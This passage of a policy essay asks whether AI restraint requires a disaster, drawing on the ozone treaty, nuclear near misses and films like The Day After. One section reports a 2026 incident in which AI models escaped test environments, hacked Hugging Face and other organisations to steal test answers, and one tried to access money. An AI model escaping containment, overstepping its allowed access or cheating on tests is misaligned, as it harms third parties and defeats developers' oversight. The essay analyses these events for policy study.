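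The treaty seems to have produced a norm as well as a law, because the Chinese government appeared embarrassed by a breach. In 2018 scientists found that somebody was releasing a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The government sent inspectors and closed illegal factories rather than defend the producers, and emissions fell.

Defenders of the premise could count the ozone hole as a focusing event, since it was a shock and Birkland's definition allows for events that only reveal a possible harm. But they would then have to give up the claim that people must first suffer a disaster. If readings from an Antarctic research station can serve as a focusing event, then in principle so can a test result from an AI laboratory.

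A bigger problem for the analogy is that CFCs, like Alar, were easy to give up. Consumers hardly noticed the change of gas in their refrigerators, and the companies that made the old chemicals could sell the new ones. Nobody has a substitute for frontier AI, because the abilities that make it dangerous are largely the ones its developers want. The ozone treaty shows that a disaster is unnecessary when restraint is easy, but we can't tell from it whether the same is true when restraint means giving up something valuable.

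In *Anticipatory Policymaking* (2015), DeLeo looked for other cases in which American institutions acted on a harm before it arrived, covering nanotechnology, global warming and pandemic influenza. Avian flu was the clearest success. The strain that alarmed officials after 2003 never infected more than about 120 people a year, but DeLeo and colleagues found that a rise of eight human cases worldwide in a quarter was associated with roughly a third more mentions of emerging diseases in the congressional record. Policymakers reviewed the liability laws that affected vaccine supply and how the government managed health emergencies.

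Flu is a weaker counterexample than ozone because it had already caused a catastrophe. The 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people, and President George W. Bush was reading a history of it in the summer of 2005. The officials were also preparing for a natural danger, so they did not have to forbid anyone to do anything.

DeLeo acknowledges that acting early is hard. He told Murphy, in *Getting Ready for Disaster*, that governments spend far more on relief than on preparation, and that officials who prepare for an outbreak that never comes cannot show that their plans would have worked. So disasters may well be the usual way policy on rare dangers changes. But we cannot tell from research on focusing events how usual this is, because scholars, as Birkland admits, tend to pick fields that are prone to disaster, and a problem that a government solved quietly would seldom get into their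 data.

### Testing a blackout against eight conditions

In debates on AI risk, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger is real. Some opponents of superintelligence doubt that a warning shot will come in time, or that governments would respond well if it did. They have proposed eight conditions an event would have to meet to lead governments to restrain AI development. Suppose an AI system, acting against its developers' wishes, shuts down the power grids of several European countries, and engineers need a week to contain it and restore supply. Hinton expects a similar blackout, but one caused by an attack that uses AI.

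1. **Likely.** Hackers cut off about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, so attacks on grids are real. Nobody has kept several countries dark for a week, and an AI system that did so on its own initiative would be a much stranger event than people using AI to do it. The chance is hard to judge.
2. **Timely.** The event has to happen while governments can still restrain AI. A system that engineers can contain in a week suggests they can, at least for a while. The Chernobyl conventions took five months and the ozone treaty more than two years from the discovery of the hole, and AI could change a great deal in two years.
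3. **Visceral.** A week without power easily meets this condition. Water pumps, card payments and petrol stations would stop, and some hospital patients would die. The Ukrainian attack made little impression abroad, but after hackers forced an American fuel pipeline to close in 2021, people who queued for petrol remembered it.
4. **Sudden.** The lights would go out within minutes, so it passes.
5. **Unexpected.** Officials have warned about attacks on power grids for years, and a blackout alone would change few minds. The surprise would be that no person had ordered it.
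6. **Attributed to AI.** This is doubtful. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, many people suspected a cyberattack. The Spanish government took seven weeks to report that the cause was a failure to control voltage, and the grid operator and the power companies went on blaming one another. In the imagined case, investigators would have to show both that software did it and that nobody was directing the software.
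7. **Producing a backlash against AI.** People would be furious, but possibly with the power companies or a hostile government. Some would conclude that grids need better AI to defend them.
8. **Met with a ready response.** Governments know how to make a grid more robust, and they could forbid AI systems from controlling one. For halting the most dangerous AI research, campaigners have drafted agreements, but the United States and China have not adopted any of them.

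The blackout meets the conditions that concern people's feelings but does poorly on those that determine what they do next. A similar but smaller blackout happened in August 2003, when about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, partly because a software fault had silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room. Congress responded in 2005 with a sensible law that made reliability standards compulsory for power companies but did not regulate software developers. Supporters of compulsory standards had been proposing them for years.

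If an event had an 80 percent chance of meeting each condition, and the chances were independent, it would meet all eight about 17 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, because the conditions aren't independent. A visceral event, for example, is also more likely to provoke a backlash. The conditions also can't all be necessary. The ozone hole was barely visceral, because nobody could feel it, and it had developed over years, yet it helped to produce one of the most successful environmental treaties. It did meet the conditions of clear attribution, at least by the time governments tightened the treaty, and of having a response ready. This suggests that campaigners would do better to work on proving what AI systems have done and on drafting agreements than to wait for something frightening.

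### Disasters that speed AI up

A disaster might also lead governments to want more AI. *Will there be warning shots?* imagines a terrorist who uses an AI system to design a biological weapon. The AI companies could reply that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build systems to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the system into helping, they could say that a more intelligent one would have seen through the trick. Both replies would have some merit, which would make them harder to resist. Investigators might not even be able to show that AI was involved, just as scientists still cannot agree on where COVID-19 came from.

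Anthropic has already made an argument of this kind. In November 2025 it reported that attackers had used its Claude models to carry out most of a hacking campaign, and argued that such models should still be developed because the same abilities make them crucial for defence. Armies are likely to reason in the same way. If a country lost a battle to AI-designed weapons, its generals would be unlikely to ask for less AI, just as Stalin did not give up on the bomb after Hiroshima.

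Yudkowsky and Soares add a reason why a clear warning about superintelligence may never come. They expect a system capable of killing everyone to be too capable to make a clumsy attempt first. A disaster that people survive would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could treat it as a problem with weak systems. Their argument depends on a contested view of how suddenly AI would become that dangerous. If abilities grow gradually, some system might be able to do serious damage but not kill everyone.

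A response aimed at the wrong target could still help. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because people in Washington already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians might likewise use a minor disaster caused by an unimpressive AI system to ban superintelligence. That would require people inside governments who wanted the ban beforehand.

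### Whether people would recognise a warning

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to waiting for a warning shot. They argue that an event alarms people only if they already understand AI well enough to know what the event means. Without that understanding, a disaster would probably confuse people. In the first days of the imagined blackout, officials in one country would suspect a storm, those in another would suspect a faulty update, and those in a third would accuse Russia. By the time investigators had identified the AI system, many people would have settled on an explanation and stopped following the story.

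The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 served as a warning to some people but not to others. Most users saw a handy tool, but those who had believed that computers were decades away from fluent conversation had to revise their view of how soon more dangerous systems might arrive, and a few of them left their jobs to campaign.

Experts have not done much better. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, people argued around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI system lying to its creators or trying to escape. Researchers have since observed both in tests. Those who wanted to play the results down could reasonably say that the behaviour was rare, that the tests were contrived or that the system was only playing a role. Each new result was also less surprising than the last.

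The history of disasters supports these campaigners. The groups that got the policies they wanted after *Exxon Valdez* and after large earthquakes had spent years preparing. But this doesn't mean campaigners should act as though no disaster will come. Those who expect a disaster to create an opportunity for new policy may want to keep draft laws ready, get to know officials, and save some of their credibility for when the public is paying attention.

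### Leaders with their own lives at stake

A more hopeful argument, which appeared in August 2026, is that AI differs from the dangers in this literature. An oil spill or a reactor accident was unlikely to kill politicians, so they could wait for one to happen, and some may have preferred to do nothing until public anger forced them to act. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including them. Once they understood that, they would treat it like the threat of war with a rival power and would not need to see it happen first. Supporters of this view point out that governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one.

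One reader replied that most people's beliefs about such things are emotional, and that abstract predictions seldom change them but something visceral does. The reader added that it need not be real, and suggested detailed scenarios, videos and even a computer game. Another reader thought that public opinion on AI could shift fast enough to matter in the 2028 American presidential primaries.

The nuclear comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because leaders who believe a technology is deadly may decide they need it before their enemies have it. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, nearly six years before the first test. Roosevelt took them seriously, and his government built the bomb because it feared Germany would do so first. Russell thinks the heads of the AI companies are in much the same position.

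Even a leader who is convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone needs some assurance that rival leaders are convinced too. A disaster that everybody saw at the same moment and blamed on the same cause might provide it. Governments can also reassure one another without a disaster, though more slowly, by sharing test results and admitting inspectors.

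## Near misses as a substitute for disaster

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. The argument's fourth premise is that only a disaster can supply the vivid example people need. If near misses can frighten people into restraint, that premise is false, and campaigners could point to a real event before anyone had died. But psychologists have found that people often take comfort from near misses.

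### Lucky escapes

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas in February 2003 because a piece of foam had come off its fuel tank during launch and made a hole in one wing. Foam had come off on most of the earlier flights for which there were pictures. Those shuttles had landed safely, and managers had come to treat the foam as a maintenance problem.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people treat near misses as successes. They described an unmanned space mission to students and to NASA employees and contractors, and asked them to rate its manager. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and in a third was saved by luck after something went wrong. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and higher than the one whose mission failed.

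In another experiment, students made their own choices as they operated a simulated Mars rover day by day, and their earnings depended on what they decided. Dillon and Tinsley showed them data on how often such vehicles failed, and gave some of them an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. The students who read that paragraph chose the riskier option more often. They gave the same estimates of wheel damage as everyone else, but the danger felt smaller to them.

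In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) showed that the effect of a near miss on later risk-taking depends on how people interpret it. People who see a disaster that did not occur, which the researchers call a resilient near miss, conclude that the house or ship can withstand the danger. If they see a disaster that almost happened, a vulnerable near miss, they conclude that they were lucky. People took more risk after a resilient near miss when deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season or drill for oil in deep water. Reminding them of the harm that had nearly happened counteracted this.

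Different people can see the same near miss as resilient or vulnerable. In an example from Dillon's *Close encounters*, a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, and residents can take this as evidence that hurricanes are nothing to worry about or that they are serious.

A vulnerable near miss, meaning one with obvious bad consequences, does not seem to make people much more careful than they would have been anyway. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) compared three groups facing an imaginary hurricane. One group read about an earlier near miss that had done no harm (a resilient near miss), another read about a vulnerable one, and the third read about no near miss. People who had read about the harmless one were less likely to protect themselves than people in either of the other groups. They were also more optimistic in general, though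 no fonder of risk. Sandman (2014), a consultant on risk communication, sums up this research by saying that resilient near misses reduce precautions substantially, while vulnerable ones leave people about as careful as those who have heard of no near miss. Expertise may not help much, since Newswise reports that in a related study of floods and hurricanes, professional risk experts also became less protective after a near miss.

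Most of these people were making hypothetical decisions. Some evidence suggests that real storms do less to make people complacent. In July 1996, many people in South Carolina fled Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon cites research that found this unnecessary evacuation only slightly affected whether they fled Hurricane Fran later that year.

In a computer game, near misses changed players' behaviour much less than disasters did. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven experiments in which 841 students repeatedly chose a house in one of three villages and lost points whenever a disaster hit it. After a disaster hit their own house, the share who moved rose by 45 to 53 percentage points, depending on the type of disaster. When it hit their neighbours but missed them, the share rose by 8 to 14 points. When it hit another village,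 they did not react. So a near miss had roughly a fifth to a quarter of the effect of a disaster. It made these students slightly more careful rather than less, possibly because seeing the ruined houses next door made it a vulnerable near miss.

The disasters themselves did not have a lasting effect on all the students in the game. Almost a third were hit at least three times, although the screen showed the risks throughout and one village was completely safe.

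### When it makes sense to be reassured

Taking comfort from a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Sandman points out that safety professionals know roughly how many near misses of a given kind occur for each accident, so they expect more accidents when near misses become more common. Most people don't know this ratio, and for them each harmless near miss is some evidence that near misses seldom turn into accidents. A worker who has heard a hundred times that a tank almost exploded may reasonably decide that it was never very close to exploding.

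Nobody knows how often AI near misses will happen or how often they will turn into disasters. A first near miss should raise our estimate of the first rate and lower our estimate of the second. Suppose a laboratory has run 98 tests of dangerous AI systems, and someone with no idea of the odds applies Laplace's rule. The rule adds one to the number of times something has happened, adds two to the number of times it could have happened, and divides the first total by the second.

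If no system has escaped, the estimated chance of an escape in the next test is 1/100, and the estimated chance that an escape would become a disaster is 1/2, because there are no past escapes to judge from. Multiplying the two gives a 0.5 percent chance of disaster. If one system has escaped and done little harm, the first estimate rises to 2/100 and the second falls to 1/3, which gives about 0.67 percent.

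The numbers are artificial, but they show why a harmless escape should worry someone who doubted that escapes were possible. Someone who already expected escapes learns less from it, and most of what they learn is reassuring.

### The Cuban missile crisis

The best historical evidence that a near miss can lead to restraint comes from October 1962, when American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for nearly two weeks the superpowers were probably closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

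At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Both ideas were older than the crisis. People had proposed a hotline for years, and the three governments had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. They disagreed about how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow, and still disagreed after the crisis, when Khrushchev offered two or three a year and the Americans wanted at least seven. They reached a treaty by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors. Britain and the United States had offered a similar treaty before the crisis. So the crisis probably created the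 political will to adopt solutions that were already available, much as Birkland would expect of a disaster.

Not everyone saw the crisis as a vulnerable near miss. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, later attributed the peaceful outcome to plain dumb luck, but many other Americans concluded that firmness had worked. Soviet leaders felt humiliated and built more missiles. People at the time also didn't know how dangerous the crisis had been. On 27 October, American warships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and the public learned about the torpedo only decades later.

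The Cuban missile crisis therefore counts against the fourth premise, though not decisively. It led to restraint within a year, although no nuclear weapon was used in it. But everyone involved knew what such a weapon did to a city, and a norm against using one had already largely formed. The crisis shows that a near miss can strengthen a norm when people remember an earlier disaster. A near miss with AI would have to make an impression on people who have no AI disaster to compare it with.

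### Nuclear accidents that changed little

Other nuclear near misses did much less to change policy, and in several cases the public did not know how serious they had been. In January 1961, an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb parachuted into a tree, and the other sank almost 20 feet into mud. Newspapers reported the crash, but officials played down the danger. Drollette, an editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes a top-secret document from 1963 in which Robert McNamara told Pentagon officials that a nuclear explosion had been averted by "literally the failure of two wires to cross". Fallout in milk helped to produce the test ban treaty that year, but Americans had no chance to react to how close they had come to a nuclear explosion in North Carolina.

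The American military has long listed 32 serious accidents with its nuclear weapons. Eric Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of such accidents, argues that the list contains errors and leaves out key events (*Interview with Eric Schlosser*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023).

Secret near misses can still teach the people who know about them. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, worked for years to make the bombs safe in fires and plane crashes. This made an accidental explosion less likely, but it could hardly affect what the public or other governments thought about nuclear weapons, since few of them knew of the problem.

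Publicity was not always enough to make a near miss a substitute for disaster. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. The press soon reported it and Congress investigated, but the main result was a separate site for testing the software. Officers had checked their satellites and radars and found no missiles, so the military could describe the incident as a success for its safeguards. The public did not learn about another false alarm, in September 1983, until the 1990s. A Soviet satellite system had reported five American missiles on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false.

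A crash near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 had a larger effect. An American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs came down on the sea ice and scattered plutonium, two years after a similar accident at Palomares in Spain. The United States soon stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. By then it also had enough missiles to manage without them. Unlike the false alarms, both crashes left contamination that a foreign government could see and complain about.

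### AI models that got out

AI had its own near miss in the summer of 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous system had attacked it. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*, OpenAI revealed a few days later that two of its own models were responsible, the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with the usual safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Without being told to, the models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test.

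They had been loose for several days before OpenAI realised, and had broken into other companies as well. The news prompted Anthropic to check its records, and it found that several of its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and broken into three organisations, in some cases as early as April. One model had tried to access money without permission.

The known damage was small. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that the intruder reached several of the company's login credentials and a limited set of its internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

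It is debatable whether this was a near miss in the psychologists' sense, which requires that chance prevented a disaster. The models were trying to get test answers and had no evident reason to do anything worse once they had them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky the models had struck another AI company rather than ordinary people. If he is right, it was a vulnerable near miss. Regardless of how close it came to catastrophe, the incident shows that a model with an ordinary goal can do things its developer would never allow.

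Anthropic's cases raise a different difficulty, which is that nobody can learn from a near miss that goes unnoticed. Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires that policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Anthropic itself did not know about its cases for months, and it went looking only because a competitor had been embarrassed. There is no way of knowing how many other near misses have gone unnoticed.

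### What followed, and who gave the incident as a reason

Headlines soon said the OpenAI system had gone "rogue". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, responded to the attack on Hugging Face by urging the government to "act before a warning shot becomes a preventable disaster." This is the clearest case of an organisation citing the incident as its reason for demanding new rules, but an advocacy group of this kind needed little persuading.

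On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for help in developing ways to slow automated AI research deliberately. As the Center for AI Safety describes it, the signatories feared that AI systems would soon build their successors with no human involved, and that competition would prevent any one company from slowing down alone. The comparison with the attack on Hugging Face is the newsletter's, not the signatories'. The letter came twelve days after Hugging Face's announcement, and some employees may well have signed because of the incident. But it takes time to draft a letter and collect a thousand signatures across rival companies, and the fear of automated research began before July.

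The same newsletter lists two new bills in Congress. The Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government halt work on a model, or stop a company releasing it or using it internally, if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Both bills would have been relevant in July. The OpenAI models escaped during internal testing, so rules that apply only to released products would not have covered them, and a company cannot switch off a model it doesn't know has escaped. But the newsletter reports the bills separately from the incident and does not give it as the sponsors' motive. The timing doesn't settle the question, because congressional staff can write a short bill in a week or two or revive an old draft when the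 news makes it topical.

On 18 July, before most people could have known whose models had attacked Hugging Face, protesters held 142 demonstrations against data centres in 42 American states. Humans First, the campaign group that coordinated them, objected to the data centres' effects on local communities. New York's governor had recently ordered a one-year halt to large new data centres. The incident gave people who wanted restrictions on AI a new example, but there is little sign that it created their campaigns.

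### Telling the story to people who had missed it

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives the best evidence of how hearing about the incident affected people's beliefs. Engagious ran focus groups in which people listened to messages about AI and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. The first round was on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. Both rounds included conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

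The July script warned of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of three AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August more details about the attack on Hugging Face had come out, and Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the attack, which most participants had never heard of. The new script was much more persuasive. People in the first round had regarded talk of catastrophe as scaremongering, but those in the second took it as a real possibility, and many were horrified.

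Hugging Face had announced the attack twelve days before the first round, and OpenAI had already admitted responsibility, yet talk of catastrophe still sounded far-fetched to conservatives. For the incident to affect their views, someone had to tell them about it and explain why it mattered, which is close to what Tinsley and colleagues found about hurricanes.

Engagious expected to persuade people by starting with problems they already worried about, such as jobs and children, and then moving on to catastrophe. It did not foresee that they would need a real example of harm. This supports part of the argument about disasters, because it suggests that a real event can persuade people when expert warnings do not. But the event killed nobody, so the result counts against the claim that only a disaster can persuade them.

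The evidence is weak, however. Focus groups are small, and Engagious does not give the number of participants or their scores. It was looking for messages that would build support for AI regulation, and had no reason to design a test that might show its script failing. It also made other changes to the script between the rounds. In August it added an admission that the dangers sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics, and replaced the claim that AI makes people stupid with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored better. The news in August may also have affected the results. To isolate the effect of the story, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to scripts that differed only in that passage, as Dillon and Tinsley did with their paragraph about near misses.

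The more important finding for policy came from the first round, where participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but accepted particular rules, such as requiring companies to report incidents. If this is typical, a near miss may change what people think AI could do but have little effect on which rules they support, because they already supported them.

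### What polls could show

Polls already showed widespread concern about AI before the incident, which left little room for a dramatic change. In a survey published in June, which the Center for AI Safety cites, 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Verasight's survey that month found large majorities for strict rules. Annenberg's second survey ended on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, so nearly all of its answers also came before the incident was widely known.

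Comparisons between these figures and later ones have to allow for the trend. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected more harm than good from AI had been rising by almost one percentage point a month, to 55 percent in March 2026, without any escape in the news. At that rate it would have reached about 60 percent by September without the incident, so a September poll that found 60 percent would be no evidence that the incident had changed anyone's mind.

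If Engagious's participants were typical in not having heard of the attack, its effect on national opinion was probably small in the first weeks. Suppose a quarter of Americans had heard of it and a fifth of those changed their minds. A national poll would move by five points, about as much as the existing trend moves it in half a year. That effect would be hard to detect, even though the story had strongly affected the people who knew it.

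### An escape or a security failure

Experts disagreed about whether the system had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that it had not run amok, because it had done what it was asked, though by cheating. Hobbhahn thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and pointed out that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to pass a test. They differed over whether a system is obeying its developers when it pursues an ordinary task by forbidden means, but neither thought the models had developed malicious aims.

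Others saw mainly poor security. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test environment seemed neither well sealed nor well monitored. He was surprised that OpenAI had only now begun to monitor a model's whole sequence of actions rather than each step separately. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called the test normal and thought OpenAI should probably have physically separated it from the internet. But he also expected people to look back on the incident as a turning point for AI safety, because models had become capable enough for a failed test to do damage in the real world.

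Poor security and a dangerous model may both have contributed, but they require different remedies. A company can fix a badly sealed test environment and continue testing, as the American military did when it moved its software tests after 1979. But if capable models will break rules to reach their goals, better security will only delay escapes. The Center for AI Safety argues that making computers secure enough to contain such models will take years, and that escapes may become common unless companies deliberately slow down.

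Neither interpretation had clearly prevailed by late August. Campaigners for regulation talked of a warning shot, security experts talked mostly about containment, and most people in Engagious's focus groups had no interpretation until someone told them what had happened. Three Mile Island divided people in a similar way. Sandman, who worked on that crisis, recalls that the public considered it a serious accident, while the nuclear industry considered it a false alarm. But the public had watched for days as officials discussed whether to evacuate, whereas people outside the AI industry had nothing to watch during the attack on Hugging Face. For most of them, the attack resembled the disaster in another village that Liang's students ignored.

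## Films, novels and scenarios as a substitute for disaster

A film can show millions of people a disaster that has not happened. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and survivors in nearby Lawrence, Kansas, die slowly of radiation sickness. If fiction like this can supply the vivid example people need, the argument's fourth premise is false.

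Fiction could encourage restraint by making a danger easy to picture, by changing what people want their government to do, or by influencing someone with the power to act. These effects can occur separately. A film might frighten millions of people without changing which policies they support, or influence a president without changing public opinion.

### Picturing a nuclear war

ABC's film caused a public row weeks before it aired, so researchers had time to question people beforehand. Fiske reviewed dozens of their studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) and found that Americans usually imagined nuclear war in the abstract, as total ruin, and mentioned wrecked buildings more than injured people. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talked almost entirely about human misery.

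The film gave viewers a more detailed and bleaker picture of nuclear war. Afterwards they expected fewer survivors, less food and medical care, and a poorer chance of rebuilding the country. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after the broadcast. They found that viewers thought about nuclear war more and that some worried about it more. Both effects were strongest among less educated viewers. People who had also read about the film or discussed it thought about nuclear war more.

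Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less desire to survive one. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent one, yet more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. Many of the other changes were as common among people who had not watched it. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that publicity caused part of the effect, but they could not say how much because they had no comparison group that had escaped the publicity.

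Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, found a clearer difference between viewers and non-viewers. They gave 370 students a questionnaire eight days before the broadcast and again ten days after it, without explaining why. Only those who had seen the film became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects. The film's publicity may already have affected all the students' attitudes before the first questionnaire.

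These effects did not last long. According to Fiske, researchers could still detect the emotional effects after about two weeks, and the extra thinking about nuclear war faded after several weeks.

National polls suggest that a real event alarmed people more than the film did. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, compares answers to a question that pollsters repeated through 1983. In June, 51 percent of Americans said they worried "a lot" about nuclear war. By late September, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the figure was 59 percent. In December, after the film, it was 60 percent. The comparison is crude because much else happened that autumn, and most people who could be alarmed may have been alarmed already. Still, it gives some support to the fourth premise, since the shooting down of the airliner was a real disaster, though not a nuclear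 one.

### Changing what people want

*The Day After* did not change what Americans wanted their government to do about nuclear weapons. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a national telephone survey on the night of the broadcast, with 510 interviews before the film and 418 after. Support for a mutual freeze on nuclear arsenals and opposition to unilateral disarmament both stayed the same. With samples of that size, the survey could easily have missed a shift of five or six percentage points, and people interviewed that night had no time to discuss the film. But Fiske cites more than a dozen reports, some based on interviews months later, and none found an effect on policy preferences.

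The one significant change in Adams's survey helped President Reagan. The share of people who declined to say whether he or his likely opponent, Walter Mondale, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47 percent before the film to 58 percent after it. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. The government had also prepared a response, which Secretary of State George Shultz gave on ABC as soon as the film ended. He said that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that preventing one had been American policy for decades.

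Viewers tended to interpret the film according to what they already believed. *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) describes two families that a television news programme followed. One supported the arms build-up and dismissed the film as propaganda to make Americans disarm. The other supported a freeze and thought the film would make people less complacent. Antinuclear groups had organised viewing parties and printed discussion guides, and doctors had cleared their schedules to counsel distraught viewers, but the hotlines received few calls.

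The film's lack of effect on policy preferences is weaker evidence about fiction's influence than it seems. About 77 percent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so the film had few people left to persuade. It also didn't discuss policy, and Nelson and Slem point out that attitudes to arms control depended on beliefs the film did not address, such as whether the Soviet Union could be trusted.

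In 1972 Donald Granberg and Norman Faye published a study of people who had watched *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a documentary showing what the bombs had done. Like *The Day After*, the documentary made viewers more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war but did not affect their policy preferences. This suggests that *The Day After* would not have changed more minds if it had shown real events.

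*Amerika*, a 1987 ABC series about life in the United States under Soviet control, had the opposite politics and was no more persuasive. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reports that 45 percent of Adams's sample thought military spending was too high before the series, compared with 42 percent of those who had watched it.

Fiction may have more effect on how urgent people think a problem is. Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before *The Day After* aired and 232 afterwards. Watching the film made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern in answer to an open question. But when asked to compare nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and American involvement abroad, viewers rated it no more important than non-viewers did. National polls show the same limits. In December 1983,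 18 percent of Americans named nuclear war or arms control as the country's biggest problem, twice the average for that year, but 52 percent named the economy.

Most Americans already tell pollsters that they want strict rules on AI, so a film that persuaded nobody new could still help if it made supporters care enough to vote on the issue. A few weeks of extra attention would help campaigners who had a bill ready, but would probably not create a norm.

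### An ice age in New York

*The Day After Tomorrow*, a Hollywood film released in May 2004, had clearer effects on its audience. In it, global warming shuts down an ocean current and plunges the Northern Hemisphere into an ice age within days. Leiserowitz (2004), in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, surveyed 529 American adults, 139 of whom had seen the film, a few weeks after its release. Of the viewers, 83 percent were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of the others. Viewers were also more likely to say that the government should make the issue a priority and that they would act on it themselves.

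People who choose to see a film about climate change may already care about it. Leiserowitz found that viewers were still more concerned than non-viewers after he adjusted for political views and other differences, but he could adjust only for differences the survey had measured. Only about a tenth of American adults saw the film, so even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised national concern by about one point. The survey also cannot show whether the effect lasted.

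Thomas Lowe, Katrina Brown and colleagues found in *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006) that watching *The Day After Tomorrow* made British viewers more anxious about climate change and more willing to act, but less inclined to believe that it would cause extreme events. Viewers had trouble distinguishing the science from the fiction. Perhaps the sight of a wave engulfing Manhattan made more modest predictions seem far-fetched too. A film that made a plausible AI danger look absurd could have the same effect.

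### Reagan at Camp David

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* six weeks before the public did. Reagan (1983) wrote in *Diary Entry* on 10 October that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed." Admirers of the film quote that line more often than his conclusion three sentences later, that America had to do "all we can to have a deterrent" and see that nuclear war never happened.

Reagan saw the 1983 television film *The Day After*, and it upset him. Soon afterwards his generals briefed him on what a nuclear war would involve, and he later wrote that the sequence of events was in several ways like the one in the film. The film gave him a way to picture what his generals were describing, but the records don't prove the larger claims made about its influence. David Craig, a television producer and academic interviewed in GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023), wrote a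 book whose subtitle says that the film helped end the Cold War. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) counts it among the events of that autumn that led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy.

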